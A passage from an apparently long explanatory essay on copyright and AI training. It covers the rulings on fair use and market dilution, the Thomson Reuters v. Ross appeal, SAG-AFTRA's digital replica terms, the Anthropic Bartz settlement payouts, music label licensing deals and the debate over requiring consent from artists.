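Responding to a new suit in May 2026, Meta drew on its earlier win and told NPR that courts had "rightly found" that fair use can cover this kind of training. That is accurate, but it leaves out Chhabria's lengthy warning that other authors might well win.

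### Whether competition from new books counts

Market dilution is the argument that large numbers of AI-made works harm the market for human works even when they copy none of them. Suppose a novelist sells 5,000 copies of her mysteries a year, and her sales fall to 4,000 after thousands of AI-written mysteries appear at a dollar each. None of the new books uses her plots or sentences. Under the fourth fair use factor, market effect, Alsup would ignore the 1,000 lost sales, while Chhabria might let them decide the case.

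Alsup thought the authors' complaint was no different from objecting that schoolchildren who learn to write well will produce competing books. The best case for his view is that copyright protects a mystery writer against people who copy her books, but not against other mystery writers, however many there are and however much they learned from her. A successful novel can start a fashion that ruins the sales of older ones, and nobody thinks its author owes damages. If dilution counted as harm, a tool would become harder to defend as it got better at producing original, lawful work, which is an odd result for a law meant to encourage new writing.

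Chhabria called the schoolchildren comparison "inapt" and accused Alsup of "blowing off the most important factor". A child who learns from a novel may write one years later, but a single user of a language model could produce an enormous number with very little effort. He could also point to the statute, which refers to the effect of the use on the market and doesn't limit that effect to copies. Copyright exists to make writing worthwhile, and readers lose a novelist who gives up because she can't sell her books, whether or not the competition copied her. The US Copyright Office had supported a similar reading in a May 2025 report, though it admitted that this was uncharted territory.

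Chhabria thought dilution was more likely to hurt the typical romance or spy novel than the work of a famous author with loyal readers. But the authors suing Meta had barely raised dilution and offered no useful evidence of it, and Meta's expert had found no sign that Llama reduced their sales.

His reading fits the statute's wording better, and AI does operate on a different scale from a classroom. Causation is the harder problem. The novelist must show that she lost a thousand sales to AI books and that the copying of her books contributed to the loss. If Meta had left out only her six mysteries, Llama would write mysteries about as well as it does now. A judge could therefore accept dilution in principle and still rule against nearly every author who sues alone. A large publisher or a class of authors would have a much better chance, since removing all their books might noticeably weaken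 the model.

### The first appeal ruling and the New York cases

The *Bartz* settlement ended the case before any appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning. The first appeal ruling on AI training came from a dispute over legal research. Ross Intelligence had trained a search tool on headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment, from Thomson Reuters' legal database Westlaw. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that 2,243 of the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had not made fair use of them. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, emphasises that the court looked at the model's purpose, which was to compete with Westlaw. Ross had shut down its service in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit.

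Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, reads the decision as bad news for chatbot makers in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* points out that the court explicitly said this was not a generative AI case. Ross's tool found passages in court opinions and didn't generate text. It also competed directly with the database Ross had copied from, so Thomson Reuters could show more straightforward harm than a novelist who blames a general chatbot for slow sales. The ruling weakens any claim that training is always fair use, but it doesn't settle the disagreement between Alsup and Chhabria or bind courts in California or New York.

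The suits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, may test more of that disagreement. They had reached summary judgment by October 2026. In a brief supporting the plaintiffs, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that training isn't transformative, that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against fair use, and that OpenAI is wrong to rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

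It also argues that a healthy market in training licences now exists and that OpenAI's unpaid copying harms that market. Both California judges had refused to count lost licence fees, and Chhabria considered the argument circular, because a developer owes a fee only if the copying isn't fair use. The argument has better prospects in New York. In 1994 the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose precedents Stein must follow, ruled against the oil company Texaco for photocopying journal articles, partly because the publishers already had a workable way to sell licences for such copies. The Second Circuit also decided the Google and Internet Archive cases, so each side has a precedent on scanned books that Stein must consider.

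## Consent and payment for creative work, 2023 to 2026

Hollywood actors won rules on AI in November 2023 by striking for 118 days. Authors later got money from Anthropic through a lawsuit, and the big record companies have been getting paid through licences.

### Forum on strikes, Luddites and streaming

Forum devoted an hour to the start of the actors' 2023 strike and another to the deal that ended it. KQED's *Historic Double Strike Shuts Down Hollywood* (2023) aired on 20 July, a week after the actors joined the writers on strike, and *Hollywood Actors and Studios Reach Deal to End Historic Strike* followed in mid-November. In the November summary, the producers listed AI safeguards after higher wages and better residuals, which are payments for reruns and streaming. They planned to discuss what the actors had "failed to attain" as well as what they had won. The guests included Eric Goins,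 who had helped negotiate the deal for the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, and Chris Candy and Marsalis Burton, actors who would work under it. None of the listed guests had negotiated for the studios. KQED's pages name no host for either program, and the November page has no transcript.

The hour with Brian Merchant came out a day later, also without a named host or a transcript. Merchant, then technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had written a history of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. According to the summary in KQED's *Why Brian Merchant, a Tech Columnist, Says He’s a Luddite*, he thinks they didn't hate technology but wanted a part in the technological revolution instead of losing their livelihoods to it. That autumn he wrote that they objected to "the specific ways that tech was being used" against them, as quoted in HOLO's *Brian Merchant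 Revisits the Luddite Legacy* (2023). In Current Affairs' *Why You Should Be a Luddite* (2024), he defines Luddism as "questioning who machinery serves".

The history mostly supports him. Knitters in Nottinghamshire petitioned Parliament as well as breaking frames, and they often spared the frames of employers who paid the agreed rates. But they lost: the government sent thousands of soldiers and in 1812 made frame-breaking a capital crime. The actors, by contrast, had a legal union, and the studios couldn't finish their films without them.

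KQED's Forum broadcast *How Musicians are Navigating Streaming Algorithms, AI and Automation* on 2 June 2023, with the rapper LaRussell and the bassist and union organiser Zack Nestel-Patt among the guests. According to the episode summary, musicians earn an average of less than half a cent per stream, so they need more than 200,000 streams to earn $1,000. The producers suggested that generative AI could make fraud and copycat tracks even easier.

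KQED's page for *Liz Pelly on Spotify and the ‘Cost of the Perfect Playlist’*, from January 2025, gives a better record of what a guest said because it includes highlights, though KQED notes that AI helped to write them. Pelly, a journalist, argued that major labels use their power to get contract terms that smaller artists can't. She also explained that one musician's protest achieves little because, when listeners are attached to a dinner playlist, Spotify can replace an artist on it who objects to the royalty rate. KQED credits the Pelly hour to Mina Kim and the 2023 hour to Rachael Myrow, an editor who also guest-hosts Forum, so neither was apparently Madrigal's. The title of his podcast episode on AI music, which KQED lists as *Going Down the AI Music Slop Chute with Camilo Landau*, is disparaging about the music but doesn't indicate his views on licences.

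### What the actors' contract required

SAG-AFTRA described the AI terms as "unprecedented provisions for consent", according to Truthdig's *SAG-AFTRA and Hollywood Reach Tentative Deal, Ending the Strike*. The terms mainly covered digital replicas, computer-made versions of an actor's voice or likeness that perform things the actor never did. The contract ran to June 2026 and had separate rules for two situations.

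If a studio wanted to scan an actor it had hired, it had to give 48 hours' notice in most cases and obtain consent that the actor signed or initialled separately. The request had to include a reasonably specific description of how the studio would use the replica. The studio then had to pay for the days the actor would have worked. For example, if an actor earned $1,200 a day and her replica performed a scene that would have taken her two more days, she received a further $2,400. To use the replica in a different film, the studio had to ask again and negotiate a new fee.

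A studio could also build a replica from existing footage without the actor's involvement, but it still needed consent and had to bargain over pay, except for uses the First Amendment protects, such as satire and biography. If the actor had died without deciding, the studio had to ask the estate or, failing that, the union. Ordinary editing that left a performance substantially as scripted or recorded didn't require consent in either case.

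These terms are much more precise than anything the visual artists or authors have obtained, but they have gaps. A studio could hire someone else if an actor refused. It could also replace a human with a wholly artificial character after notifying the union and giving it a chance to bargain, but the union had no veto. The contract did not ban training on past performances. LAist reported in *As Actors Vote To Ratify Strike Agreement, Concerns About AI Remain* that many performers were still worried about AI during the ratification vote. About 78 percent of voters approved the deal, on a turnout of roughly 27 percent.

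The union struck again, this time over video games. Forum covered that strike in KQED's *How AI in Video Games is Affecting Performers* (2024), whose summary mentions demands for transparency and consent but doesn't name a host. The agreement that ended the strike in 2025 let performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike. Without that right, a company could have used replicas of striking performers to continue production.

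Novelists and illustrators can't easily do what the actors did. Most are self-employed, and American antitrust law can treat independent businesses that agree on prices as a cartel. Even if illustrators could legally strike, a strike would put little pressure on a developer that already had their drawings.

### What an author gets from Anthropic

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to the $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement on 20 July 2026. By then, authors or publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the more than 482,000 books it covers, according to the Associated Press story *Judge approves $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books used to train chatbot* (2026). Dividing the fund by the number of books gives $3,112 each, which matches the $3,100 a title reported in an NPR story carried by KALW.

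Lawyers' fees and costs come out before anyone is paid. For trade books the default was then an equal split between author and publisher, so for one title:

author's share = ½ × (1 − f) × $1.5 billion ÷ 482,000

Here f is the fraction of the fund that goes to fees and costs. The Associated Press report doesn't give the fee award. Federal courts in California usually start from 25 percent, though judges often award less from a very large fund. At 25 percent, a novelist with one eligible book gets $1,167. At half that rate she gets $1,362, so each percentage point costs her about $16. An author who has recovered the rights from the publisher, or who published the book herself, can keep both halves of the payment. If the unclaimed 9 percent of the money went to the other claimants, each payment would rise by about a tenth.

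The settlement left out far more books than it covered. Anthropic had more than seven million pirated files, many of them duplicates, or about 15 for every book the settlement covered. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and the copyright owner had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The owner also had to have registered it either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. These rules excluded many foreign and self-published books. The settlement also paid nothing to authors whose books Anthropic had only bought and scanned.

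The registration rule reflects who can claim statutory damages. Owners who register in time can claim $750 to $150,000 a work when the copying is wilful, without proving that they lost any sales. For 482,000 books, that is between about $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic paid roughly four times the minimum and avoided a trial that could have ruined it.

The settlement paid for Anthropic's piracy, though newspaper accounts often wrongly describe the money as compensation for training. Only the pirated library was going to trial. The settlement covers Anthropic's past conduct, requires it to destroy the pirated files and gives it no licence for future training. Authors also kept any claims about what Claude produces. Alsup's ruling that training is fair use remains in place, and Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, pointed to it when she welcomed the approval. The authors'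 lawyer, Justin Nelson, called the settlement "the largest known copyright recovery in history".

The settlement offered authors payment years after Anthropic had copied their books without their consent. They could take the money or opt out and sue for themselves.

### Who negotiates in music

*AI Music is Singing Like a Canary in a Coal Mine* (Jackson, 2026) quotes the singer-songwriter Tift Merritt, who was angry after hearing an AI song made in her style. She felt that someone had stolen and imitated her work, and that such songs would "flood the already difficult and devalued marketplace". A licence might deal with the complaint about theft, but it could easily make the flooding worse, since it gives the AI company a secure legal basis for producing more songs.

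The main defendants in music are Suno and Udio, whose software generates complete songs from a text prompt. Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued both in 2024. Nastia Voynovskaya, a guest on the 2023 Forum hour, reported for KQED in October 2025 that the record companies were negotiating licences with Suno and Udio by that June. Universal settled with Udio later in October, and Warner settled with Udio and then Suno in November. The deals were for licensed services planned for 2026. In January 2026 Udio also signed with Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels. In March, The Decibel's *How much AI music is in your playlist?* (2026) described record companies settling with AI companies as a general development.

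Musicians mostly did not take part in the negotiations. A recorded song has at least two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording. The label often owns the recording copyright and can usually license the recording without asking the people who played on it. Warner promised that its artists would control whether their names, voices, likenesses and compositions appeared in new AI songs. That control is valuable, but it is separate from deciding whether a model may train on their old recordings.

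The companies haven't published their rates, so it is hard to say how much musicians receive. Suppose a label receives $1,000 for a singer's recordings and her contract gives her 20 percent, or $200. If she hasn't earned back her advance, the label may credit the $200 against it and send her nothing. A session drummer who took a flat fee may have no share. Isidore (2026), in *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music*, still treats who should be paid, and how, as open questions. Spotify now lets users generate AI remixes, according to a 2026 note on KQED's *How Will Artists Adapt to AI in the Music Industry?* (2025).

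Maya Ackerman, who founded an AI songwriting company, told KQED that critics who concentrate on copyright end up helping Sony, Universal and Warner, which own most of the material. She would rather critics demanded tools that help musicians instead of replacing them. Joey La Neve DeFrancesco of United Musicians and Allied Workers wants a law, and his group backs a bill in Congress that would create a new streaming royalty for human creators only. The royalty would pay musicians directly, whatever their labels had agreed, but the bill wouldn't give them a say over AI training.

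### Should developers have to ask first?

The case for asking first rests mainly on timing. An artist can refuse before training, but afterwards the developer has already used her work and would have to retrain the model to remove it. Opting out also unfairly burdens the artist, who has to find out which companies are copying her pictures, learn each one's procedure and deal with copies on other people's websites. By March 2023 artists and the platforms hosting their work had withdrawn some 80 million pictures from the training of the next version of Stable Diffusion, but this was only a little over 1 percent of LAION's index, and it did not affect the earlier versions of Stable Diffusion people had already downloaded.

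Payment can't replace the right to refuse, at least for illustrators. If Stability had set aside $100 million for the 2.3 billion pictures used to train its first public model, the payment would have been about four cents per picture. An illustrator with 300 drawings among them would have received about $13 and might reasonably have preferred to refuse.

Companies also have more choice than they sometimes admit. Antonio Rodriguez, a Suno investor, told Rolling Stone that he probably wouldn't have invested if the company had started with label deals, because he thought it needed to build the product "without the constraints" (quoted by KQED). Suno and Udio maintain that their training is fair use, but Rodriguez was describing a business decision, and licences followed after the labels sued.

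The best argument against requiring consent is that nobody could ask every owner. Spending one dollar per picture to trace its owner would have cost Stability $2.3 billion before it paid any artists. Many owners are also impossible to find. The Anthropic settlement had a list of registered books and offered about $3,100 for each, but nobody had claimed about 43,000 of the titles. The owners of anonymous pictures on old web pages would be far harder to find.

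A permission rule might also entrench the largest companies. Universal or Getty can license a huge catalogue in one contract, which a rich developer can afford but a university laboratory can't. An illustrator outside the big catalogues may never get an offer. Ackerman's objection fully applies here, since the artists inside those catalogues depend on contracts they signed long before anyone was thinking about AI.

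Supporters of requiring permission can reply that a developer should leave out works whose owners it can't find. Adobe came close to this with its image generator, Firefly, which it trained largely on its own stock library and on pictures that were openly licensed or out of copyright, but some contributors complained that they had agreed to sell stock pictures, not to train a competitor. Another answer is a collective licence, like the ones American radio stations buy to play millions of songs without negotiating over each one. This makes licensing much cheaper and can include small artists, but it takes away each artist's power to refuse a particular user.

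The cost argument therefore seems strong for pictures scraped from the web but fairly weak for books and recorded music, where developers could ask permission first because publishers, labels and registers already exist. For web pictures, artists can probably get at most a collective payment with a workable opt-out, which wouldn't satisfy those who object to training at any price.

Any of these schemes requires artists to know whose work a company used. California legislators discussed this at a Stanford University hearing reported in December 2025. Levy writes in *Stanford hosts special hearing to discuss AI and copyright protections* that Danny Lin, an animator and president of The Animation Guild, described Hollywood's creative sectors as "bleeding out before her very eyes". Mark Grey, copyright counsel at OpenAI, insisted that AI assists creative professionals and isn't replacing them.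 Both could be right, because if AI lets three animators do the work of five, it helps those three and replaces the other two. In the answer Levy reports, Grey discusses jobs but not whether OpenAI should have asked the animators before using their work.

The bill under discussion, AB 412, would make developers disclose their use of copyrighted material. It still had to pass the State Senate, and Levy points out that companies could try to avoid disclosure by claiming trade secrecy. That would be a serious loophole, because an artist can't refuse or charge for a use she doesn't know about. The writers who sued Anthropic in *Bartz* could list the books it had downloaded only because their lawsuit forced the company to hand over its records.
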